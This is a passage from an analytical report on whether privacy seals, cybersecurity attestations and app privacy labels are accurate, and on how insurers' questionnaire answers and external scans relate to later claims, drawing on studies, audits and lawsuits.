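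TRUSTe's better objection was that SiteAdvisor is not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe promised only that a site followed its stated privacy policy and gave users notice and choice, while SiteAdvisor penalised sites for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending huge amounts of email. The objection answers the claim that Edelman caught TRUSTe's members breaking its rules, but it does little to defend the seal as a guide to which sites would cause trouble. Edelman also cites some evidence on privacy itself, from an earlier study by Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection.

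TRUSTe also said that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards rating sites untrustworthy. But SiteAdvisor rated uncertified sites in the same way. If it wrongly rated an equal share of both groups untrustworthy, the groups would look more alike than they were, and the true ratio would be larger. The objection holds only if SiteAdvisor made this mistake more often with certified sites, and the comparison of complex sites addresses the most obvious reason it might.

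Edelman's seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board is a conflict of interest, because the study makes SiteAdvisor look more useful than its rivals. He disclosed the seat, and the ratings came from automated tests on a huge number of sites, which would be hard to tailor to one paper. But he chose the measure, and a replication using another company's ratings would be more convincing.

The dispute over the four individual sites Edelman had named went badly for TRUSTe. TRUSTe replied that two of them, Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah, had left the programme, that a third, FunWebProducts, was on its list because of a database error, and that the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that TRUSTe's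 list had apparently also included six sister sites of FunWebProducts by mistake. If FunWebProducts and all six sister sites were among his 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them would cut TRUSTe's rate of untrustworthy sites from 5.4% to 4.7%. Bringing it down to the 2.5% rate among other sites would take about 28 such errors.

Later events also weakened TRUSTe's claim to be rigorous. In 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it advertised between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case. It said the missed checks involved companies with multiyear contracts and made up less than 10% of the total, according to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014).

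### Why a bad seal can survive

TRUSTe stayed open, and hundreds of firms renewed their seals every year. The firms could have tested the seal's value by showing it to some visitors and not to others, so they probably had reason to think it brought in business. If the seal gave visitors no information, they should eventually have ignored it, and the scheme would have closed as websites stopped paying for it.

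Edelman's explanation is that some users learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that carried it in the past. TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies that preferred private certification to government regulation, so early users had good experiences with certified sites. Dubious sites could then buy the seal and benefit from its reputation until users noticed. Edelman also mentions the simpler possibility that some users never notice, in which case a worthless seal can be profitable indefinitely.

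Slow learning predicts that a seal's members get worse over time. Edelman tested this with old copies of TRUSTe's membership list:

| Date | Certified sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 28 | 0% |
| January 2000 | 1,467 | 1.8% |
| January 2002 | 1,532 | 2.6% |
| April 2004 | 1,225 | 2.3% |
| January 2006 | 1,554 | 3.4% |

(The last figure is below 5.4% presumably because it covers the whole membership, including unpopular sites.)

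The trend fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A rate of zero among 28 sites means little. Edelman also had no ratings from before SiteAdvisor existed, so he assumed each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. A dishonest site that held the seal in 2000 but shut down by 2006 might be missing from the data, which would make the rates for the early years too low.

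### What decides who joins

A certification fee on its own can keep out honest firms while letting in bad ones. Suppose a seal would earn a dubious website an extra $50,000 a year and a well-known honest one $20,000. Both would join if the fee were $8,000, but only the dubious one would if it were $30,000. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000, so price can't explain why their members differed so much.

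Strict rules are better at keeping dishonest firms out because complying costs those firms more. For example, a dubious site that makes $60,000 a year from selling email addresses will stay out of a program that bans such sales, while an honest site that doesn't sell them loses nothing by joining. BBBOnLine had about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices, and applicants needed a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. Some of its later rules repeated existing obligations, such as the legal duty to let people unsubscribe from emails.

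The dubious site could also join and ignore the rules. The threat of expulsion does little to prevent this, because the site would lose only a seal it would not otherwise have had. If the seal brings in $50,000 a year, the site recovers an $8,000 fee in about two months and profits after that, and Maxmoolah kept its seal for more than a year. To deter such sites, a scheme has to expel them quickly or add a penalty to expulsion, such as a fine or bad publicity.

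Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years, and that it did not conclude that any of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, such as its public expulsion of Gratis Internet. But TRUSTe had cleared Gratis after an investigation in 2004, and New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the details of 7.2 million users.

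The certifier's income also matters. Both seals charged the sites they certified, so they lost a fee whenever they rejected one. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for negligent decisions, or having a regulator publish the complaints about their members. BBBOnLine's record suggests that a certifier can stay fairly strict even if its members pay for it, but strictness kept the scheme small. When Edelman studied it, it had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The same organisation's less demanding "reliability" seal had about 50,000 members, and their sites were somewhat less trustworthy.

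## How often attested controls turn out to be in place

An organisation's attestation may be wrong, and finding out how often this happens requires comparing attestations with actual practice. Few people have a reason to pay for that. Most of the comparisons come from insurers who have just received a large claim, government auditors, and computer scientists who can test thousands of phone apps automatically. All three groups found many wrong attestations, but only the computer scientists checked enough cases to estimate a rate.

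### Two insurance lawsuits

International Control Services (ICS) is an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, with about 150 employees. In March 2022 its president signed an application for cyber insurance and a separate attestation about multi-factor authentication. Health-ISAC (2022), which shares security information among health companies, reports from the court filing that ICS said it used the control in many situations. Travelers issued a policy that took effect on 4 April. The law firm Reed Smith (2022) puts the policy's value at $1 million. In May, criminals hit ICS with ransomware, apparently for the second time in two years.

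Travelers investigated the attack and concluded that ICS had multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. The law firm Browne Jacobson notes that the server and other systems had none. The insurer sued on 6 July, arguing that it would never have issued the policy had it known this. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) describes the suit as possibly one of the first of its kind. Seven weeks later, according to Insurance Journal, the two sides agreed that the policy was void from the start, so ICS had no cover for the attack or for anything else. No judge tested Travelers' account, but ICS would probably not have given up its cover so quickly if it had a good answer.

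An earlier case is much weaker evidence because it rests on accusations by an insurer that stood to save millions, not on an inspection. Cottage Health, a hospital network, suffered a breach in 2013 that exposed the records of 32,500 patients, and it settled their class action for $4.125 million. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, sued in 2015 to avoid covering the breach. The policy excluded losses from any failure to "continuously implement" the safeguards Cottage had listed in its application. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Columbia relied on the patients' allegation that Cottage or a supplier had left unencrypted records on a system open to the internet. The court dismissed the suit that July without deciding whether the application was false, because the policy required the parties to try other ways of resolving the dispute first, according to Morrison Mahoney, another law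 firm. Columbia then sued again, filing a *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016).

Lawsuits like these show that some attestations are false, but not how many. Suppose 850 firms attest to multi-factor authentication, 700 truthfully and 150 falsely, and that 3% of the truthful firms and 9% of the others have an incident each year. An insurer that investigated every incident would look at about 35 firms a year and find false answers at about 14 of them, or 39%, although only 18% of all 850 firms answered falsely. If the insurer counted only the cases it took to court, the share would be close to 100%, because insurers bring these cases only when they believe the attestation was false.

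### Defence contractors

American defence contractors provide better evidence because auditors inspected some of them without waiting for an incident. Contractors that keep sensitive but unclassified military information on their own networks must follow NIST SP 800-171, a government standard with 110 security requirements, and must attest when bidding that they comply or will comply. *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises five audits of 29 contractors by the DoD Office of Inspector General. In all five, the officials who awarded the contracts had no process for checking whether contractors met the requirements.

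The most detailed of the five is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). Auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, mostly because the contract had expired or the firm held no relevant information on its own network, and added one from an earlier audit. They inspected the security controls of nine contractors.

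According to the audit's detailed findings, none of the nine contractors had fully implemented multi-factor authentication. Two had none, and seven had not put it on every workstation. The audit's summary lists seven contractors as falling short on this requirement, rather than nine. Seven allowed weak passwords, and six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities. If the nine were a random sample, probably no more than about 28% of contractors fully met the multi-factor authentication requirement.

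The audited contractors were not a random sample, and the auditors concentrated on the requirements they considered most important. Not every gap was a false attestation, because the rules let a contractor comply by having a plan to implement a requirement later. But some contractors seem to have had no such plan. One system administrator told the auditors that multi-factor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses, and another firm considered it unnecessary because its building was secure.

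Since late 2020, contractors have also had to score themselves. A perfect score is 110, and contractors lose one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, down to a minimum of −203. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to these scores because contractors generate them, and reserves higher confidence for assessments by government staff.

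MORSECORP, a contractor to the Army and Air Force, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, which implies at most six unmet requirements. According to the Department of Justice, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, with 78% of the requirements, or about 86, unmet. MORSECORP kept reporting 104, and in March 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) notes that MORSECORP admitted these facts and that the settlement mentions no breach. No one has reported an incident at the company, despite the 246-point gap between its claimed and real scores.

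MORSECORP is an unusual contractor. Its settlement was only the ninth since the Justice Department began a campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). These investigations usually start with whistleblowers, hotline complaints, referrals or incident reports, so they involve firms that somebody already suspects. A settlement also doesn't always establish that the attestation was false. The health insurer Centene and its subsidiary Health Net paid $11.25 million in February 2025 while denying the allegations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

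Many contractors doubt their own scores. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, commissioned a survey of 302 of them in May 2026. The average self-score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. But only 65% of respondents were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). One plausible reason is that contractors had started to check their answers more carefully because outside assessments were due to begin that November. The average of 51 also shows that many contractors admit to large gaps.

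The outside assessments were part of a programme called CMMC, which the Pentagon announced in 2019 "to move away from a 'self-attestation' model of security" (Federal Register, 2024). MeriTalk reported another 2026 survey, in which 63% of contractors that had already had an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Contractors in general would probably have done worse, since the firms already assessed were presumably the best prepared: the assessments were not yet compulsory, and 97% of these firms had hired help to get ready.

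The Pentagon suspended the compulsory assessments in July 2026 after government research suggested that they would drive many companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). For now it relies on self-assessments and some government inspections. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in October that a task force had since proposed short- and medium-term changes. The compulsory assessments would have produced thousands of pairs of self-scores and inspections, which would be far better evidence than nine contractors and a few settlements.

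### Privacy labels on apps

Researchers can check many attestations about software by running the programs and observing what they do. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to fill in a privacy label listing what data an app collects and why. Apple doesn't verify the labels, so they are attestations. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested them by running apps automatically on iPhones for about three minutes each and recording the data they sent out. The study counted data as collected only if it left the phone, which is also Apple's definition.

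Of 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had privacy labels that didn't match their behaviour. In 3,281 of these, the label left out at least one kind of data that the app collected. In the other 142, the developer disclosed the data but gave wrong or incomplete reasons for collecting it.

The sample wasn't random, so 67% is not an estimate for the whole App Store. Xiao and colleagues concentrated on apps that use Apple's functions for reading data such as location and device identity, because an app that uses no personal data has little to mislabel. They also deliberately included apps whose labels disagreed with their own privacy policies, which made up about a quarter of the tests. But even if every one of those labels was wrong, more than half of the rest were wrong too. A three-minute test will also miss data that an app collects only during longer use, which could make the 67% too low, while mistakes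 by the software that inferred why an app collected data could have made it too high or too low.

Other studies compare a developer's statements with each other, which can show that one is wrong but not which one. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined the equivalent labels on 70 Android apps by hand. In 37% of them, the developer denied sharing data with third parties although the app's privacy policy indicated otherwise. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 apps available on both iPhone and Android, in which 60% gave different accounts of their privacy practices in the two stores. Some of that 60% may really behave differently on the two systems, but probably not all of them.

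### Why the answers are wrong

Some of these inaccurate attestations are surely lies. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research finding that fewer people want an app when its label discloses that it collects sensitive data, which gives developers a motive to lie. But proving a lie requires evidence of what the person who signed knew. The clearest example here is MORSECORP, which kept its reported score of 104 after a consultant had told it the real score.

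Many app developers don't know what data their own apps collect, because the apps include other companies' code, such as tools for advertising or for measuring how people use the app. Apple still holds the developers responsible for whatever that code collects. Xiao and colleagues examined the instructions that 18 suppliers of such code gave developers for filling in Apple's privacy label, and found that 14 sets were wrong, incomplete or vague. An analytics tool called Flurry collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its instructions didn't include location in the data to declare, so even a developer who followed them carefully would have published a false label.

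Ambiguous questions cause errors too. "Complies or will comply" covers both a contractor with every safeguard in place and one that has only written a plan. Technical requirements can also be narrower than they sound. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the requirements that government assessors most often found unmet. Encryption that has passed a particular government test came first, and multi-factor authentication came second. A firm can encrypt everything and still fail the encryption requirement because its product was never tested.

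That control is easy to deploy partially. ICS had it on the firewall and seven of the nine audited contractors had it on some workstations, so all of them could say that they "used" it. If a partial deployer wants insurance or a contract, it will answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The government's scoring method gives no credit for partial implementation, with minor exceptions, according to a presentation by its assessors at DIBCAC (2020). An honest firm that counted its half-finished controls could therefore score itself far higher than an inspector would.

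Finally, a true answer can become outdated. ICS signed its attestation in March 2022 for a policy that would run until April 2023, and a firm can add many unprotected servers in a year. Cottage's insurer tried to deal with this by requiring the safeguards to continue after the application. *Matcha* (2024) cites research suggesting that many Apple labels are out of date because developers changed the app but not the label. Answers could become outdated even faster at AI companies, which replace their models every few months.

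Not every error makes the organisation look better. In the study of 70 Android apps, developers over-reported on 11% of the labels, for instance by declaring that the app collected every type of data on the list. Declaring everything protects the developer from being accused of hiding something, but users can't learn from the label what the app collects.

### What wrong answers do to the statistics

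How wrong answers affect the link between attestations and incidents depends on who gives them as well as on how many there are.

Suppose 1,000 firms apply for insurance. Of these, 700 have multi-factor authentication and a 3% chance of an incident each year. The other 300 lack it and average 9%. Half of those 300 are otherwise well run and have a 5% chance, while the other half are badly run and have a 13% chance. The table shows what the insurer would see on average under different patterns of misreporting, including the relative risk for firms that say they don't have multi-factor authentication.

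| Who answers wrongly | Firms answering yes | Their incident rate | Firms answering no | Their incident rate | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 700 | 3.0% | 300 | 9.0% | 3.0 |
| A random fifth of all firms | 620 | 3.6% | 380 | 6.8% | 1.9 |
| A random half of firms without the control | 850 | 4.1% | 150 | 9.0% | 2.2 |
| The 150 badly run firms without it | 850 | 4.8% | 150 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
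| The 150 well-run firms without it | 850 | 3.4% | 150 | 13.0% | 3.9 |

Random errors shrink the link because they put some protected firms in the no group and some unprotected ones in the yes group, which makes the groups more alike. As long as misreporting is unrelated to a firm's other risks, the size of the effect follows a simple rule:

observed gap = true gap × (share of yes answers that are true + share of no answers that are true − 1)

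When a random fifth of firms answer wrongly, 90% of the yes answers and 63% of the no answers are correct. The true gap of 6 percentage points shrinks to 6 × (0.90 + 0.63 − 1), or about 3.2 points. The insurer could still use the answers but would need roughly two and a half times as many firms to detect the difference with the same confidence. An analyst relying on the observed relative risk of 1.9 would also underestimate how much safer the protected firms are.

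The last three rows each contain exactly 150 false answers, all false yeses. The relative risk is 2.2 if a random half of the unprotected firms give them, but only 1.05 if the badly run half do. In that case, the insurer would probably conclude that the question was useless, because the firms still answering no lack the control but do most other things well, including filling in forms accurately. If the badly run firms were even worse than in this example, firms answering no would look safer than firms answering yes.

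The last row is more surprising because the question predicts incidents better with the false answers than it would with accurate ones. This could happen if most wrong answers came from partial deployment. Firms that had protected nearly all their systems would say yes and firms that had protected none would say no, so the answers would separate competent firms from careless ones. Correcting the nearly compliant firms' answers to no would make the data more accurate but lower the relative risk from 3.9 to 3.0.

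The evidence on accuracy doesn't settle whether false attestations come more often from badly run firms, which hide the link between attested controls and incidents, or from nearly compliant ones. MORSECORP claimed near-perfect compliance while missing most of the requirements, so it belongs in the first group. The seven contractors that had multi-factor authentication on only some workstations might belong in the second, depending on how many workstations they had left out. An insurer therefore can't use an error rate alone, even one as high as the 67% for Apple's labels, to decide whether to ignore the answers. It has to compare the answers with later insurance claims.

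## What questionnaire answers say about later insurance claims

A few insurers and brokers have compared firms' questionnaire answers with their later claims. Firms that report more safeguards generally have fewer claims, but for most questions the difference is modest. Nobody appears to have published a study showing how much the answers add to what an insurer can learn from a firm's size, its industry and an external scan of its systems.

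### What insurers ask

*Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) examines 24 application forms that British and American insurers and brokers had put online. It compares the questions with two lists of good practice, the international standard ISO/IEC 27002 and a list from the Center for Internet Security that ranks controls by priority.

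Of the 24 forms, 23 covered protection from malicious software, 22 legal and contractual obligations, 19 backups and 18 encryption. None covered whether the firm kept an inventory of its devices or its software, although these are the top two items on the ranked list. Only one mentioned administrator privileges (the power to change settings and install programs), and only for social media accounts. The forms focused more on whether a control existed than on whether it worked. Fourteen had a question about regular backups, but only five had one about whether the firm tested that it could restore its data from them.

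Woods and colleagues suggest several reasons for these gaps. Insurers care most about the losses they cover, which often exclude stolen trade secrets and damage to reputation. Policies tend to last a year, so insurers favour controls that work quickly. Long forms put customers off. Insurers also had little data to help them choose questions. One underwriter quoted in *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024) described overhauling a company's approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020: "candidly, it was from my understanding and not from real data".

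The forms date from 2008 to 2016, and insurers have since added questions, especially about multi-factor authentication. But two of the subjects neglected in these forms later proved to have the strongest links with claims.

### Matching answers with claims

The most direct published test is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Clients of Marsh, the company's insurance broker, fill in a self-assessment with hundreds of questions about their security. Marsh McLennan matched these answers with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021, counting both paid claims and "notices of circumstance", in which a client tells its insurer about an event that ends up causing no insured loss.

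Most questions required a yes or no. Where they didn't, Marsh McLennan set a threshold. For one question about devices, for example, only firms that chose "75% to 100%" counted as a yes. It then calculated what it calls the signal strength of each question:

signal strength = P(incident | no) ÷ P(incident | yes)

This is the relative risk for firms that answer no.

Marsh McLennan also reports how many firms answered yes to each question and an overall incident rate of 9.6%. If that rate covers the same firms, the incident rate among firms that answered yes is 9.6% ÷ (share answering yes + share answering no × signal strength). The last two columns of the table come from this formula.

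| What the firm says it does | Share answering yes | Signal strength | Incident rate, yes | Incident rate, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses software that enforces security settings on its systems (hardening) | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45% |
| Manages administrator rights on staff computers (privileged access management) | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Runs advanced security software on its computers | 82% | 2.23 | 7.9% | 17.5% |
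| Aims to fix high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Tests staff with fake phishing emails every year | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Aims to fix critical flaws within a week | 53% | 1.57 | 7.6% | 11.9% |

Marsh McLennan advises firms to prioritize hardening because it has by far the highest signal strength. But a yes to the hardening question is almost useless to an insurer, because it lowers the expected incident rate only from 9.6% to 8.1%, and about four in five incidents happened at firms that said yes. A no is a strong warning sign, but few firms give that answer. A yes to the question about administrator rights cuts the expected rate by more than half. Questions about practices that few firms follow are therefore better for finding unusually safe firms, while questions about practices that nearly all firms follow are better for avoiding the worst ones.

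The question about fixing critical flaws has a weaker association with later claims than the question about fixing high-severity flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. If the answers measured only the benefit of fixing the flaws, the reverse should be true. The difference may be chance, but a firm that quickly fixes even flaws below the critical level probably has a good IT department, and its answer may reflect that.

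Answers about multi-factor authentication were surprisingly weak predictors of incidents. The question about remote access had a signal strength of only 1.25. The questions about administrators' accounts and the most sensitive data scored 0.85 and 0.84, so firms answering yes had slightly more incidents than firms answering no. Firms that answered yes to all three had about 31% fewer incidents than firms without these protections, a signal strength of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that authentication has a strong effect only if a firm uses it everywhere. That is plausible, because an intruder needs only one unprotected way in, but there may be too little data to show it.

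### How reliable these numbers are

Marsh McLennan's report doesn't give the number of firms studied, but a Marsh web page about it refers to "hundreds of responses". If there were 500 firms, only 20 would have answered no to the hardening question, and about nine of those would have had an incident. The 95% confidence interval for the signal strength of 5.58 would then run from roughly 3 to 10, so the effect would be real but its size very uncertain. The 5.58 is probably too high, since the top result among many questions tends to be partly due to luck. The result for authentication is much weaker. If half of the 500 firms had authentication everywhere, the interval around 1.44 would run from about 0.8 to 2.5, so there might be no effect.

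The analysis also looked at each question separately, without adjusting for other factors. Educational organisations had an incident rate of 18.8%, about twice the average, and only 16% of them managed administrator rights in the way the question described. Some of that question's signal could therefore come from educational organisations having more incidents for other reasons. This effect is probably small. If education made up a tenth of the sample and the control did nothing, the difference between industries would produce a signal strength of only about 1.1, well below the question's 2.92. Differences in general competence, which exist within every industry, could explain far more of the signal.

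Two other problems are harder to measure. Marsh McLennan doesn't say whether each firm answered before or after its incident, so the results show an association but not necessarily that the answers predict incidents. Firms that lacked important controls also risked being refused insurance, and a firm without a policy can't make a claim. If the refused firms stayed in the data, they would make a "no" answer look safer than it is.

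Marsh McLennan's incident rate of 9.6% is far above the one claim per hundred policies implied by the NAIC's national figures. Marsh McLennan counted events that caused no insured loss, and its clients are presumably larger than average. The signal strengths may therefore not carry over to small firms.

### When nearly everyone says yes

Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise in 2025, this time with thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of firms that said they used endpoint detection and response (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack) rose from 82% to 91% in two years. The share with a target time for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Use of multi-factor authentication was at 90% to 100%,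 and Marsh McLennan found that it no longer distinguished between firms as well as it once had.

A question can lose most of its value this way even if the control remains just as effective. Suppose firms with authentication have a 5% chance of a claim each year and firms without it have a 10% chance. The table shows what happens as more firms adopt authentication.

| Share answering yes | Share of all claims at firms answering no | Firms needed to detect the difference |
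|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 900 |
| 80% | 33% | 1,600 |
| 95% | 10% | 5,800 |
| 99% | 2% | 28,000 |

(The last column gives roughly the number of firms needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in one year of data.)

The relative risk is 2 in every row. At 50% adoption, an insurer that declined every firm answering no would avoid two thirds of its claims. At 99% adoption, it would avoid only 2% of them, which is close to the result of insuring every firm.

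But high adoption can't fully explain authentication's weak signal. In the 2023 study, 96% of firms said yes to the hardening question, yet it had the highest signal strength. When one group shrinks, the relative risk falls only if the two groups also become more alike, for instance because badly protected firms move into the yes group. That may well have happened with authentication, which was one of the three controls that insurers raised most often, according to the 2023 report. A weak firm therefore had good reason to install the minimum and say yes, or to say yes falsely. The three controls didn't include hardening, but they did include controlling administrator rights. That question still had a strong signal, perhaps because most firms were still willing to answer no.

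An insurer can recover some of the lost information by asking how widely a firm uses a control, or what kind it has. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives three such results:

- Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident than firms that didn't.
- Each 25% rise in the share of computers covered by endpoint detection went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If these reductions compound, a firm with full coverage would have about 34% fewer breaches than a firm with none.
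- Firms whose authentication could resist phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into giving away a login, had a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than firms with weaker authentication.

These effects are much smaller than the 2023 ones. A 13% reduction is a signal strength of about 1.15, and a 9% reduction is about 1.10. The effects are smaller partly because a firm with good authentication should differ less from a firm with mediocre authentication than from one with none. Sample size may also matter, since estimates from thousands of firms are less prone to extreme values than estimates from hundreds.

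The announcement gives no margins of error, which could be wide. With 5,000 firms split evenly and the 2023 incident rate, a measured reduction of 9% would have a 95% confidence interval from 23% fewer incidents to 8% more. Even the 13% figure could be due to chance. The endpoint result is more convincing because risk kept falling as coverage rose, but it too could reflect better-run firms installing the software on more of their computers.

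The rehearsal result also looks more like a sign of good management than a direct effect, since rehearsing helps a firm respond to a breach but it isn't obvious why it would prevent one. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages firms to improve their other controls, but it is at least as likely that firms with good controls are more inclined to rehearse. The control's rank is also unclear. The announcement puts response planning fifth, behind hardening and other controls, but Marsh McLennan also issued a version that puts it fourth and doesn't mention hardening.

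### Having a control and running it well

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies of security controls and real incidents, 11 from industry and seven from academia. The studies' methods differed too much to compare effect sizes directly, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. The best predictor of incidents was a firm's attack surface, meaning the systems and services an intruder could try to get in through, followed by how quickly the firm fixed known flaws. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, and that laws requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk.

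Woods and Seymour's best example is multi-factor authentication. A study of Microsoft accounts found that it reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%, but in Marsh McLennan's 2023 report it was the least effective control, with a signal strength of 1.44. They suggest that organisations apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more skilful attackers.

But the two results could both be right even if every firm had installed authentication perfectly. Suppose 30% of incidents begin with a stolen password and the rest begin in other ways. Authentication that stopped all of the password attacks would reduce incidents by 30%, which is a signal strength of 1.43. So a low signal strength for an organisation doesn't show that the control is badly implemented.

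The general conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Most of the evidence on attack surface and patching comes from scans, which measure them by degree, while most of the yes-or-no results come from one Marsh McLennan study. None of these results compares a yes-or-no answer with a measure of quality for the same control in the same firms. The largest effect in the Marsh McLennan study was also for a yes-or-no question about hardening. The 2025 Marsh McLennan report tests the idea more directly and states it more cautiously. In a passage quoted by Insurance Portal, it says that the quality of implementation "may be as important as the presence of controls".

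The review is more useful for its criticism of the research. Woods and Seymour point out that industry reports often omit details of their methods, disclose sample sizes inconsistently and don't go through academic peer review. They also warn that testing one variable at a time can produce spurious results. In one study they cite, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of victims without it. Authentication doesn't help a firm restore its data, so the most likely explanation is that firms with authentication were better prepared in general. General preparedness could also explain almost every result in Marsh McLennan's table.

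Woods and Seymour also describe a study by Neil Gandal and colleagues that asked firms about their safeguards and the attacks they had suffered in the past year. Of the firms with six simple safeguards, such as a strong password policy and up-to-date software, 42% had been attacked, compared with 80% of firms without them. The relative risk was about 1.9 for the six safeguards together. Firms reported both their safeguards and their attacks, so a firm that exaggerated its security might also have played down its incidents.

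Nearly everyone producing this evidence has something to sell. Marsh McLennan sells security advice as well as running an insurance business. In September 2025, its research centre and Okta published a report on the benefits of identity security, which Okta sells. Okta's *New report* (2025) puts the potential reduction in average yearly losses worldwide at $202 billion to $306 billion.

The review has a commercial connection too. Seymour and Woods, who wrote it, reported no potential conflict of interest, but the month after it appeared they presented its findings to American insurance regulators on behalf of Coalition, a cyber insurer. The agenda listed Seymour under Coalition and Woods under the University of Edinburgh. By March 2026, the acknowledgements in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) listed both under Coalition.

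Coalition continuously monitors its customers' systems as part of its policies, so it benefits from the idea that an insurer learns little from a one-off yes on a form. The review also includes Coalition's own claims data. This doesn't make the review's conclusions wrong. Woods and Seymour discuss the bias in industry studies at length, and they argue that the steps they recommend are hard to turn into products. That is true of patching but less so of monitoring a firm's attack surface, which is close to what Coalition offers.

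### What outside scans find

Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared claims and notices from 2018 to 2021 with scans by Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. Bitsight supplied data on 365,000 organisations. Its overall rating and 13 more specific measures correlated with incidents to a statistically significant degree. Among the specific measures, how quickly a firm fixed important flaws had the strongest correlation. The published summary ranks the measures but doesn't report how much riskier the firms that scored worse were.

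Gallagher Re, a broker that helps insurers buy their own insurance, published *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* in 2023. In the paper, a model trained on Bitsight's scans was good at finding the riskiest fifth of firms but barely distinguished among the rest. Most of the scan data added nothing to its predictions, and a firm's revenue and industry were better predictors than any scan result. Five scanning companies also disagreed widely about which firms were risky, which suggests that some were measuring the wrong things.

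Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) studied a larger set, 62,000 firms in 67 countries, with just over 1,000 substantial claims. When firms were ranked by scans alone, the worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to have a claim as the best fifth. The ratio rose to 6.93 when the ranking also used each firm's revenue, industry, location and insurance limit. Gallagher Re estimates that dropping the worst fifth would have cut an insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums it pays out in claims, by about 16%.

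Some of the model's predictors had little to do with security. Bitsight staff sometimes check by hand which systems belong to a firm, and the firms they checked were more likely to have a claim, regardless of revenue. This is probably because Bitsight is more likely to check firms that are more exposed in some way that revenue doesn't capture. Scan data, like questionnaire answers, can make a firm look careless when it is only more exposed.

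Coalition's scans found larger differences for particular weaknesses. Woods and Seymour report that policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. In later Coalition figures, cited by Seymour and Woods, firms with a certain Cisco device exposed to the internet were 4.7 times as likely to claim. Such findings can become outdated quickly, both because attackers change their methods and because an insurer that discovers a product is risky may refuse firms that use it or require them to protect it.

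Scans cover only internet-facing systems, so they generally can't show whether a firm monitors its network, restricts administrators' rights, trains its staff or has working backups. Questionnaires cover these practices, and Marsh McLennan found some of its strongest signals among them. Woods and Seymour describe the choice between scans and questionnaires as one between good data on part of the network and poor data on all of it.

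### Comparing the two

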